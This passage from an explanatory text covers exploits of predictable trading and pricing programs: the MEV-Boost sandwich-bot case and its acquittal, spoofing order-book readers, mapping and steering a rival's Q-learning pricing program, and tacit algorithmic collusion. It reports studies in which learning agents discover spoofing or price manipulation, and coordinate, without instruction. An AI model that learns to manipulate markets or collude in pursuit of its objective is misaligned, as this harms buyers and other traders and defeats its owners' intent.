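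The brothers could now see the bots' purchases and rearrange the block. They removed their bait orders and sold the bots the same thinly traded coins. The bots' own sales then failed, leaving them with coins that the indictment, quoted by DL News, called "effectively worthless". The exploit itself took about 12 seconds. Prosecutors put the loss at about $25 million, while Flashbots, which maintains the software, put it at about $20 million in its *Post mortem* (2023).

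### Separating the pattern from the bug

So much money was in the block because the bots were predictable. The brothers knew which orders the bots would try to sandwich, so they could choose the coins and prompt the bots to spend millions on them. According to Chowdhary, prosecutors at the trial gave the example of a bot that paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens, a purchase that makes sense only if the rest of the bundle goes through.

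The brothers profited because a bug in the relay revealed the block's contents while they could still be changed. If the relay had kept the contents hidden until it was too late, the bots would have bought, let the bait orders through and sold at a profit, and the brothers would have lost money despite knowing exactly how the bots would react. With the bug but no bait, the brothers could have interfered with whatever trades happened to be in the block, but they could not have made the bots put $25 million into coins of their choice.

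The bots' owners could have reduced the loss by capping how much the bots spent on any one thinly traded coin, without hiding their strategy or fixing the relay. The cap would have limited how much money each bait could attract, but it would also have ruled out some profitable trades. Timber Hill's case is simpler, because the traders relied only on how its program set prices.

### Was it fraud?

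US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. The brothers asked the court to acquit them, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025) offered a brief in support that December. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026.

Wire fraud requires a *material misrepresentation*, roughly a false statement that could influence the recipient's decision. The header contained false data, but Clarke found that this "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay did not check the two fields, so it would also have released the block if they had been correct. The money-laundering charge depended on the fraud charges, so it failed too.

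Under Clarke's reasoning, false data counts as fraud only when it can affect what a program does. Oddly, this means that if a program checks very little, its owner will find fraud harder to prove than if it checked carefully, even though the program may be easier to exploit.

The bots did react to the bait. Coin Center, which campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency networks, lists both the bait and the false signatures as alleged misrepresentations in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections*, and calls both ordinary tactics among competitors. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions and noted that the brothers had not made them on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. US law does ban spoofing, placing orders one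 intends to cancel, on regulated futures markets.

According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), Clarke accepted that the brothers' scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case to a 2022 exploit of the trading platform Mango Markets, in which a court had overturned the charges on similar reasoning. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed crimes they had not been charged with.

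### Who bears the cost of a predictable program?

Both rulings left the programs' owners with their losses, but for different reasons. The Norwegian majority weighed the traders' methods and the harm to the market, so a larger or less open scheme might have led to a conviction. Clarke asked whether the evidence could prove fraud, and without a material misrepresentation, the size of the loss did not matter.

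If each case had been judged by the reasoning used in the other, the outcomes might have differed. The day traders made no false statements, so Clarke's reasoning would probably have cleared them of wire fraud too. The brothers would have had more trouble with Webster's test. They took far more money, and the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, cited an indictment alleging that they used shell companies and multiple private addresses to hide their identities and the proceeds. Such concealment, if proven, would be quite unlike the openness that counted in the day traders' favour.

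One practical argument for making owners bear these losses is that they choose the program, can see what it loses and can change it. Coin Center makes a similar argument about the Ethereum bots, whose owners had bet large sums that their software could outcompete others and exploit ordinary users. It adds that Ethereum already had a penalty for signing two conflicting blocks, and had automatically imposed it on the brothers' validator. But that penalty was modest compared with the $25 million at stake, so it could hardly have deterred anyone who expected the scheme to work.

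The argument fits Timber Hill better than the bots' owners, because Timber Hill could change its own pricing rule, and did. The bots' owners could limit how much they staked, but they could not fix the relay's code, and according to Flashbots most relays had the same vulnerability. Flashbots and the relay operators fixed it, but Flashbots reported in its *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) that the fix had made the relays slower, including for people who had never run a sandwich bot.

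## How does spoofing deceive algorithms that read the order book?

The Oslo day traders moved Timber Hill's prices by buying shares, whereas a spoofer tries to move prices with orders that never trade. A spoofer who wants to sell at a better price might place a large order to buy, wait for other traders to raise their prices, sell to them and then cancel the large order. This works only on traders who take other people's unfilled orders into account.

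### Reading the book

A *limit order* states the highest price a trader will pay or the lowest price they will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the *limit order book*, the exchange's public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. A *market order* trades immediately at the best price in the book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, give this example of a book:

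| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 |
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 |
| Buy | 101.00 | 200 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 |

The order to buy 200 shares at 101.00 is a spoof. It raises the number of shares buyers seem to want at the prices shown from 32 to 232, while sellers offer 47. Traders can summarise a book by its *volume imbalance*, which is the buy quantity minus the sell quantity, divided by their sum. The spoof moves the imbalance from −0.19 to 0.66, on a scale from −1 (only sellers) to 1 (only buyers).

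The spoofer runs little risk of having to buy the 200 shares. Sellers fill the three-share order first because it pays the better price of 101.01, and a fast program can cancel the spoof once those three shares are gone. Until the program cancels it, anyone with enough shares to sell could fill the spoof. The order is real, but it gives the false impression that somebody wants 200 shares.

Reacting to an imbalance is usually sensible. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, studied Nasdaq data from October 2017, counting only shares at the best price on each side. They called a book buy-heavy if buyers wanted more than twice as many shares as sellers offered (an imbalance above one third), and sell-heavy in the opposite case. Market orders to buy Intel shares arrived about 16 times a minute when the book was buy-heavy and about three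 times a minute when it was sell-heavy.

This pattern makes a buy-heavy book valuable to a seller. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to estimate that a limit order to sell Intel shares at the best price had a 24% chance of filling within five seconds when the book was buy-heavy and a 10% chance when it was sell-heavy.

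### What a spoofer could earn

In simulations by Cartea and colleagues, an honest investor had five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares. Limit orders fetch a better price than market orders, but they may not fill in time. On average, the investor sold 7,200 shares through market orders and only 1,800 through limit orders.

A spoofing investor sold 11,700 shares, 7,200 through limit orders and 4,500 through market orders. The total included 2,700 extra shares that the investor bought when other traders filled some of the fake buy orders. Even so, spoofing earned the investor about $3,600 more on average, or 40 cents for each of the original 9,000 shares. The price ended about 52 cents higher than it would have without spoofing.

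These figures assume that everyone trusts the book and that the authorities impose no fine. As the expected fine rises, the most profitable strategy uses fewer fake orders, and eventually none. Spoofing on this scale is also conspicuous. When Intel's book was sell-heavy, it averaged 5,833 shares at the best selling price and 1,513 at the best buying price. Making it buy-heavy would have taken fake buy orders for about 10,150 shares, more than the investor wanted to sell.

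### A simulated market with two kinds of trader

Wang and colleagues built a simulated market to study how spoofing affects traders who can choose whether to read the order book. Each simulation has 28 or 65 ordinary traders and lasts 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps and offers to buy or sell one unit of a security whose value fluctuates around 100,000. Traders see only a noisy estimate of that value, and each has private reasons to hold more or less of the security.

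*Zero-intelligence* traders set their prices from their own valuation, adding or subtracting a random profit margin. They may accept the best available offer, but they don't infer anything from the rest of the book, so a spoofer can't mislead them.

*Heuristic-belief-learning* traders use recent orders to estimate which prices others will accept. For an order to buy at price P, the estimated chance of success is

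(A + S) / (A + S + R)

where A is the number of recent buy orders at P or less that traded, S is the number of sell orders at P or less, and R is the number of buy orders at P or more that went unfilled. The trader multiplies this chance by the profit from buying at P, and picks the price with the highest result.

Suppose a trader values a unit at 105 and is deciding whether to bid 100 or 102. At 100, A + S is 10 and R is 10, so the chance is 50% and the expected profit is 2.5. At 102, A + S is 14 and R is 6, so the chance is 70% and the expected profit is 2.1, and the trader bids 100. Now a spoofer offers to buy 200 units at 100, and the order stays unfilled long enough to count as rejected. R at 100 rises to 210, the chance falls below 5%, and the expected profit falls to about 0.23. An unfilled order at 100 is no evidence against a higher bid, so the figures for 102 don't change and the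 trader bids 102 instead.

The spoof has not changed what the trader thinks the unit is worth. It has made the trader think that low bids will fail.

The simulated spoofer starts at step 1,000 and keeps an order for 200 units one tick, the smallest price step, below the best genuine bid. Wang and colleagues assume that the spoofer can move this order instantly, so the order never trades and the spoofer faces less risk than a real one would.

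### Who reads the book, and who loses?

Spoofing works only if some traders read the order book, so Wang and colleagues first tested whether traders would choose to read it. They gave the traders seven zero-intelligence strategies and four book-reading ones, simulated many combinations of these strategies thousands of times each, and looked for approximate Nash equilibria, where no trader gains by switching strategy. They did this in nine settings that differed in how much the security's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it.

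Without a spoofer, traders read the book in most settings. In the markets with 65 traders, between 32% and 95% did so in equilibrium. Reading was most common when the value was stable and traders' own information was poor. The only settings in which nobody read the book had 28 traders, large fluctuations and fairly good private information.

Next, Wang and colleagues added the spoofer while keeping everyone's strategy fixed. Prices rose in every setting, and rose more in the smaller markets. They measured the damage by *surplus*, traders' total gains from trading. With 28 traders, the book readers together lost an average of 184 points of surplus, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19, partly because they could sell to book readers who were overbidding. With 65 traders, the book readers lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40. The net losses were less than 1% of the maximum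 possible surplus.

The spoofer's own gain was small. In a separate experiment, a trader bought one unit cheaply, waited 1,000 steps and sold it at a higher price. This was profitable even without spoofing, because the price tended to return to its average. Spoofing during the wait raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 points in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones. A spoofer with more units to sell could presumably have gained more, but the result suggests that spoofing can do considerable damage even when the spoofer profits little.

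### Why traders keep reading

Traders who read the order book could protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the book. Wang and colleagues tested whether they would by letting all the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present. Fewer read the book, but in most settings many still did.

A ban on reading the order book would be a poor remedy for spoofing. In the smaller market with a stable value and accurate private information, it would have reduced total surplus far more than spoofing did. When traders could read the book and there was no spoofer, nearly all of them read it, and surplus was about 18,200. With a spoofer, 78% still read it, and surplus was 18,076. When nobody could read the book, surplus was 16,929.

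Algorithms that read the order book benefit other traders as well as themselves. Their bids combine information from many traders, which usually brings prices closer to the security's true value. However, in two of the larger markets with very noisy private information, surplus was slightly higher when nobody could read the book. Because these algorithms rely on other traders' orders, a spoofer can also mislead them.

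### Hiding part of the book

An exchange could make spoofing harder by hiding the best few prices on each side. A spoofer then has to place the fake order further from the best price, where it has less influence, and can't easily see how many genuine orders would be filled before the fake one. Wang and colleagues tested this in three settings with 64 ordinary traders and one who could choose whether to spoof.

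With a stable value and poor private information, the potential spoofer always spoofed when the whole book was visible and never did when the exchange hid one price on each side. Hiding those prices raised the other traders' surplus from about 41,800 to 41,950. Their surplus would have been about 42,200 in a fully visible market without spoofing, so this recovered a little over a third of the surplus lost to spoofing.

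Hiding more prices didn't reliably work better. In the setting with medium fluctuations, hiding one price gave four equilibria, three of them without spoofing, but hiding two gave an equilibrium in which the trader spoofed 90% of the time. When the value fluctuated a lot, hiding prices did more harm than the spoofing. Surplus was about 41,700 with a visible book and a spoofer, and at most 41,600 with one price hidden. With four hidden, it fell to about 39,700 because everyone had stopped reading the book.

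A spoofer might try to uncover the hidden prices by placing small test orders. Wang and colleagues found that this took several attempts per time step to be worthwhile, and that other traders sometimes accepted the test orders. Profits also varied erratically with how aggressively the spoofer probed, so a good probing method would be hard to find.

### Reading more selectively

Traders can also protect themselves without help from the exchange. Since a spoof does the most damage just behind the best price, Wang and colleagues let book readers ignore all orders at the second-best price. This cost them little when there was no spoofer, because most of the useful information was in the best prices.

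In the setting with a stable value and poor private information, spoofing cut the surplus of ordinary book readers from about 42,100 to 41,700. When all the traders used a selective version of the same rule, surplus was about 42,100 even with spoofing. In some equilibria, however, everyone kept using the ordinary rule, so traders might not switch even if they would all be better off.

A spoofer who knows which price the traders ignore can place the fake order at another price. Wang and colleagues found that spoofs further from the best price earned less, so ignoring that price should still limit the damage.

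A second change had book readers offer slightly better prices than their calculations recommended. This raised surplus with and without spoofing, because more trades went through, but spoofing still reduced it. Combining the two changes gave the best results, with about the same surplus whether or not there was a spoofer.

### Spoofing in busy and quiet markets

A market is *liquid* if people can trade large quantities quickly without moving the price much. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a market maker to a similar simulation and varied how closely its offers clustered around the security's value. They also made the spoofer more realistic by limiting it to adjusting its orders about once every 50 steps, so other traders sometimes accepted the fake ones.

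The best spoofing strategy depended on how liquid the market was. In the most liquid market, a spoofer did best by asking 10 ticks more than the security's estimated value and selling often, and in the least liquid, by asking 140 ticks more and selling less often. Spoofing earned much less in liquid markets, where it also did less harm to traders that read the order book.

Book readers counted the market maker's sell orders as evidence that low bids could succeed, which offset the effect of the fake buy order. The market maker also undercut the spoofer, so when book readers did raise their bids, they often bought from the market maker instead.

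Speed mattered most in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that arrived every 50 steps earned 34.5% more than one that arrived about every 170 steps, but only 12.6% more in the least liquid one.

Evidence from real exchanges is mixed. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange in which spoofers favoured volatile shares in smaller companies, which fits the simulation fairly well. But they also cite a Taiwan Futures Exchange study in which spoofing was associated with high trading volume. Spoofers need people to trade with, so a very quiet market may not suit them either.

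### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

A program can learn to manipulate a market without anyone telling it to. García Arenas, with Álvaro Cartea and Patrick Chang, considers a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. The algorithm observes how many shares it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place ordinary orders at the best buying or selling price, and its goal is to make money without holding too many shares for too long.

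An algorithm may learn to spoof even if nobody gives it an action labelled "spoof". A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, which makes a later sell order more likely to fill. The most profitable sequence may therefore start with the buy order, even when the algorithm is trying to sell.

García Arenas derives conditions under which this happens and checks them against data for six Nasdaq stocks, including Apple and Tesla. For every stock, the best strategy involved manipulation if the market maker was willing enough to hold shares. Manipulation was less attractive when the gap between buying and selling prices was narrow. When two market makers both used learning algorithms, these could also learn to coordinate their manipulation.

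The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy of this kind, as long as its orders are large enough to tilt the book. An algorithm that learns better is therefore more likely to manipulate the market, unless its owner changes its goal. This prediction comes from a model fitted to market data and does not show that firms' programs are already doing this.

A learning program may also discover how to manipulate prices without fake orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a simulated market where trading ten times as many shares at once moved the price only about 26% more. Many small purchases could therefore raise the price further than one large sale lowered it, much as in the Timber Hill case. After 500 practice rounds, the agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in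 the last one. This strategy made money on average when prices were moderately volatile.

The experiment's design weakens the evidence that the agent discovered the pattern independently. The agent's reward favoured buying at each step, and the rules required it to finish with no shares, so much of the pattern was built in. At the highest level of volatility, which Tsaknaki and colleagues based on real Microsoft prices, even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made no statistically significant profit.

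### A law about intentions

The United States banned spoofing in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Intent is essential because honest traders cancel orders all the time. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and that half of all orders last less than a second.

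Prosecutors can sometimes find evidence of intent in a program's design. In the first US criminal case under the ban, against the trader Michael Coscia, the prosecutor told the jury that his software was "designed to cancel". A learning algorithm may contain no such instruction. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says this is a challenge for regulators, who must show an intent to deceive even if the algorithm developed the manipulative pattern by itself. The legal scholar Tom Lin similarly argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* that securities laws were written for people with recognisable bad intentions.

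García Arenas finds that a market-making algorithm that learns sometimes does better if another trader accepts its misleading order, because it can then resell the shares quickly at a profit. Such an order distorts the book just as a spoof does, but it hardly fits a definition of spoofing based on the intent to cancel.

Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by making firms responsible for testing their software. García Arenas notes that EU rules already require firms to check that their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways. Fines could also influence a learning algorithm that has no intentions, if its owner includes the expected fine in the algorithm's goal. But owners have little reason to include it if regulators can punish only deliberate manipulation.

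### Were the victims programs or people?

The best-known spoofing case began in April 2015, when US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts. Shortly before the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes, he had allegedly used a program to place about $200 million of orders betting on a fall in the market, and changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Gu and colleagues put his profit from spoofing at $40 million. US regulators concluded that he had helped unbalance the market, but Wang and colleagues note that later research has cast doubt on whether he caused the crash.

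The largest penalty came in 2020, when JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle US charges that its traders had spoofed precious-metals and Treasury futures markets. Researchers are still working on better ways to find spoof orders. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), for example, addresses manipulation spread across several price levels.

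A spoofing conviction doesn't necessarily show who was deceived, because US law defines spoofing by the spoofer's intent. Prosecutors need not prove that the order deceived a particular trader, human or automated.

Timing can provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2013 notice by Britain's financial regulator. A trader placed large sell orders, which pushed the price down until the trader's genuine buy order filled. The trader then replaced them with large buy orders, which pushed the price up, and sold at a profit. The whole sequence took 0.6 seconds. People could hardly have read the book and placed new orders twice in that time, so the traders who reacted were almost certainly using programs.

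Many programs use the information that spoofers distort. García Arenas cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that firms' trading algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 inputs and that volume imbalance was among the most important. But a program with hundreds of other inputs may be harder to mislead than the simulated traders, which relied on a short record of recent orders and their own estimate of the security's value.

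Spoof orders that stay in the book for minutes could also mislead people who read it. A person who followed the simulated traders' rule by hand would make the same mistake. Automation lets a spoofer exploit that mistake within a fraction of a second, many times a day. None of these studies tests whether an experienced human trader would become suspicious sooner than a program.

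## What happens when rivals can learn a pricing algorithm's rule?

An online shop's prices are public, so a rival can study the program that sets them by changing its own price and watching the response. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple if-then rules are still far more common in online retail than programs that learn.

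A pricing algorithm's rule can be easy to work out. In 2011, two sellers' programs drove the Amazon price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) reports that one of the programs charged 1.270589 times the other seller's price. Anyone who compared a few pairs of prices could have found the multiplier, and the other seller could then have chosen what the program charged next by setting its own price.

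### Mapping a rival's responses

Rocher and colleagues tested how much a firm could gain from learning a more complicated rule. In their simulated market, two firms sell the same product at prices between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.04. Production costs nothing, and each firm sees both current prices before choosing its next one. One firm uses a pricing program whose rule does not change. The other, the attacker, starts out knowing nothing about the program.

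The frozen program was trained with *Q-learning*, a form of trial-and-error learning. For every pair of current prices, it keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible next price. During training it sometimes tries random prices and corrects its estimates. After training it always picks the price with the highest estimate, so it always responds to the same pair of prices the same way.

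The attacker therefore needs to see the program's response to each pair of prices only once. It tries random prices and records the responses. When it has tried every price from the current pair, it takes the shortest known route to a pair from which it still has prices to try. The records gradually form a map of price pairs, with arrows from each pair to those the attacker can bring about next.

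Once the map is complete, the attacker searches it for the loop of prices with the highest average profit, since it can repeat a loop indefinitely. It then steers the market to that loop by the shortest route and stays there.

Mapping took at most 1,753 steps, or about six days if a program changed its price every five minutes. Rocher and colleagues note that some Amazon sellers' programs change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. The attacker may lose sales while it explores, but it can lose fewer by exploring at night, when few people are buying.

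### What the attack earned

Rocher and colleagues attacked three published Q-learning programs, each in the kind of market it was designed for. The table gives average profits per step. The second column shows what two firms earned when both used the same program.

| Designer of the program, and how buyers behave | Two copies of the program | Program under attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart: everyone buys from the cheaper firm | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
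| Klein: the same, but fewer people buy at higher prices | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.243 |
| Calvano and colleagues: some people buy from the dearer firm | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.363 |

In the first market, the attacker gained 0.6 although the program had almost nothing to lose. Rocher and colleagues illustrate this with a medicine that costs €1 to make and that 100 people will buy at any price up to €26. The program charges €21, and the attacker charges €16, sells to all 100 buyers and makes €1,500 in profit. Ordinary competition would have brought the price down to about €1. The attacker's profit comes from the buyers, who have no cheaper option because the program's price is so high.

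Exploitability, as defined earlier, doesn't measure this. No policy can guarantee a profit in the first two markets, since a rival can always undercut it down to cost, so a program that earns nothing there has an exploitability of zero no matter how much it helps the attacker. In the second market, the program's owner did lose the 0.091 it would have earned against a copy of itself, and in the third it lost about a sixth of its profit.

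The attack also worked in markets with two frozen programs and one attacker, which earned 0.280, 0.238 and 0.277 in the three kinds of market. But the map grows from 625 price combinations with two firms to more than 15,000 with three. Real markets would be harder still, because demand fluctuates and sellers come and go. The simulated attacker also knew that its rival had stopped learning, whereas a real one would have to infer this from the rival's behaviour.

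### When the rival retrains

A firm whose profits collapse will probably switch its program off or retrain it. Rocher and colleagues simulated retraining by letting the program learn again after each attack. The attacker then drew a new map and attacked again.

Against the first program, the attacker made money for three rounds before both firms' profits fell to nearly zero. Against the second, each side did well after its turn to adapt, but these profits generally shrank. Against the third, the attacker's profit after each new attack fell from 0.36 to about 0.27 over ten rounds, while the program's profit rose and fell without a clear trend. So an attacker's first profits may not last, but retraining doesn't reliably end the exploitation.

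### Giving the rival no reason to intervene

The attacker can avoid this contest by ensuring that the rival also does well. It uses the same map but looks for the loop with the highest average profit for the two firms together. Rocher and colleagues call this *adversarial collusion*. Each firm then earned 0.300 in the first market, 0.091 in the second and 0.255 in the third. The attacker found the best such loop within 420, 438 and 1,451 steps, respectively.

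Sharing halves the attacker's profit in the first market, but it may earn the attacker more in the long run. Suppose the rival would notice an ordinary attack after a month, and both firms would then earn nothing. The attacker would make 0.6 a step for that month. By sharing, it would make 0.3 a step for as long as the arrangement lasts, so it would earn more in total if the arrangement lasts longer than two months.

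Adversarial collusion is less harmful to buyers than its name suggests. In the medicine example, both firms charge €16 and sell to 50 people each, so buyers pay the same as during the ordinary attack. In a similar example based on the second market, they pay €6 instead of €12. In the second and third markets, the two firms' combined profit was the same as when both had used the same program, but adversarial collusion lets one firm produce this outcome alone, whatever program it uses itself.

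The attacker can also try to avoid notice by keeping the rival's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. With this strategy, it earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360, much more than by sharing equally. But Rocher and colleagues expect the strategy to be less stable, because the rival can still see that the attacker earns far more.

### Why a quick and predictable response keeps prices high

Two firms can also keep prices high without working out each other's pricing programs, if each knows the other will respond at once to a price cut. Suppose the kettle shop has one competitor. Both buy kettles at $8, and 100 customers a day go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge $12, each makes a profit of $200 a day.

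A shop that cuts its price to $11.99 gets all the customers and earns $399 a day, instead of $200, until the other shop responds. If that takes a week, the cut brings in almost $1,400 extra. If the other shop's program matches the cut within a minute, the cut brings in about 14 cents extra, and both shops then earn $199.50 a day, so cutting the price is no longer profitable.

This works only if each shop knows how the other will respond. A shop that expects a slow response will be tempted to cut its price, so the owner of a price-matching program wants competitors to understand it. Here, predictability earns both shops $200 a day at their customers' expense. The effect depends on which rule is predictable, though. Two programs that always undercut each other by one cent would soon bring the price down to $8 or less.

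*Tacit collusion* occurs when firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Human managers can do this, but pricing programs can monitor competitors constantly and respond within seconds.

### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn to collude tacitly without being instructed to. In each round, two Q-learning programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the prices from the previous round. Their designers gave them no information about the market or about cooperation, and the programs could not exchange messages.

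Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is a firm's average profit after training, π_N its profit under ordinary competition and π_M its profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how the programs learned. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that perfect collusion in this market would raise profits by 51%, so a Δ of 0.85 means profits about 43% above the competitive level.

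To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues waited until both programs had settled down, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78, for example, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and in the example it reduced the future profits of the program that made it by 3–4% on average.

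The programs priced much more competitively when they gave little weight to future profits, or when they had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. More competitors also helped buyers, but not by much. Δ was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very clever opponent could do little to exploit the trained programs. In their tests, neither program could have gained more than about 1% on average by switching to a better response to the other. This seems to contradict Rocher and colleagues, whose attacker earned 0.363 against such a program, compared with 0.233 for a copy of the program.

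Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Calvano and colleagues valued near-term profits more than distant ones, whereas Rocher and colleagues measured the long-run average, which ignores the cost of reaching the best loop. Rocher and colleagues also stopped training after at most a million rounds, when the program was still choosing about 2% of its prices at random. A program that has not quite finished learning may have more weaknesses to exploit.

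### Is it really punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues dispute that these programs learn to collude. They show that strategies with no reward or punishment can produce the same pattern of a price cut, a response and a gradual recovery, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. In a simplified version with only two prices, they found that many of the high prices did not come from collusive strategies.

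Den Boer and colleagues also object that the learning is far too slow. With mid-range settings from the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down. At one price change every five minutes, this would take about eight years, and the firms would charge many random prices along the way. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But den Boer and colleagues cite a finding that collusion breaks down when programs move from training to a real market, where they meet unfamiliar opponents.

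Other economists have found that prices become competitive if a program also considers what it would have earned at the prices it did not choose. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs do learn genuine collusion if they explore at random and learn only from the prices they try. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that collusion depends heavily on the program's design.

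### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices to a public database, so competitors' programs can follow every price change. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The data don't show which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, explain the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. It counted a station as a user if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most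 of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's decision to adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it, because a station is more likely to adopt if its brand's headquarters supports the software.

Clark and Ershov report that the software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. The increase occurred only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. (Assad and co-authors had put the two increases at 9% and 28% in an earlier working paper, and some later studies still quote those figures.)

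Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because software that only helped stations predict demand should have benefited stations without competitors too. Stations in fully automated areas also began to behave more like the price-matching kettle shops. They became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

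Even so, nobody has seen the programs' code. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms. They also can't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, which could have coordinated prices by pooling its customers' data.

### Higher prices without threats

A predictable response can raise prices even if it punishes nobody. Suppose two car parks have no costs, and each fills 24 − 2p + r spaces a day when it charges p dollars and the other charges r. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges $8 and earns $128 a day.

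Now one of the car parks installs a program that always responds immediately with its most profitable price, while the other sets a new price once a week. The owner of the slower car park knows that if they charge more, the program will too. Their best price is about $8.57, and the program responds with $8.14. The slower car park earns about $128.60 and the faster one about $132.60. The program's owner gains more because the rival can count on the program's response. Often overriding the program would weaken this effect.

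Brown and MacKay studied such differences in speed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). They concluded that unequal pricing technology can raise prices, make mergers more harmful to buyers and cause firms to charge different prices, as quoted in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025). A firm that installs such a pricing program commits itself to a way of responding, which is a form of the commitment discussed earlier.

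*Algorithmic Collusion without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) considers a seller that doesn't respond to its rival's prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper, paying up to $10. Anna charges $4 or $10 with equal probability, whatever Ben does. Ben's program tries different prices and learns which earns the most. At $3.99 it sells to everyone every day and earns $399. At $9.99 it sells only on the days when Anna charges $10, but it earns an average of $499.50 a day.

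Ben's program therefore settles on $9.99. Anna sells to everyone on the days when she charges $4, and earns $200 a day on average. If both had competed fully, the price would have fallen to almost nothing. Anna gains because the odds of each price are stable enough for Ben's program to learn. She also needs each day's price to stay secret until Ben has set his, or he would undercut her $4 as well.

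### Does collusion take two?

Whether this counts as collusion is disputed. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that it does not, because collusion requires choices by at least two parties and only Anna is behaving non-competitively. Ben's program finds the most profitable price, as any good pricing program should when demand is steady. Hartline adds that a sensible definition of collusion must leave every seller a reasonable way not to collude, and that Ben has no better option.

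Hartline's argument makes sense as a way of deciding whom to blame, and the law on collusion is largely about blame. But it doesn't help the customers, who pay $4 or $9.99 for something that costs nothing to supply. Hartline accepts that the example still poses a problem for regulators, because Anna's prices look the same whether she is manipulating the market or is just bad at setting prices. He concludes that regulation has to cover both cases.

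Adversarial collusion is hard to call collusion for the same reason when only the attacker knows about it. Rocher and colleagues suggest that EU law might treat it as a concerted practice, a form of illegal coordination, if someone could prove that the rival had learned of the manipulation.

### Who chooses the settings?

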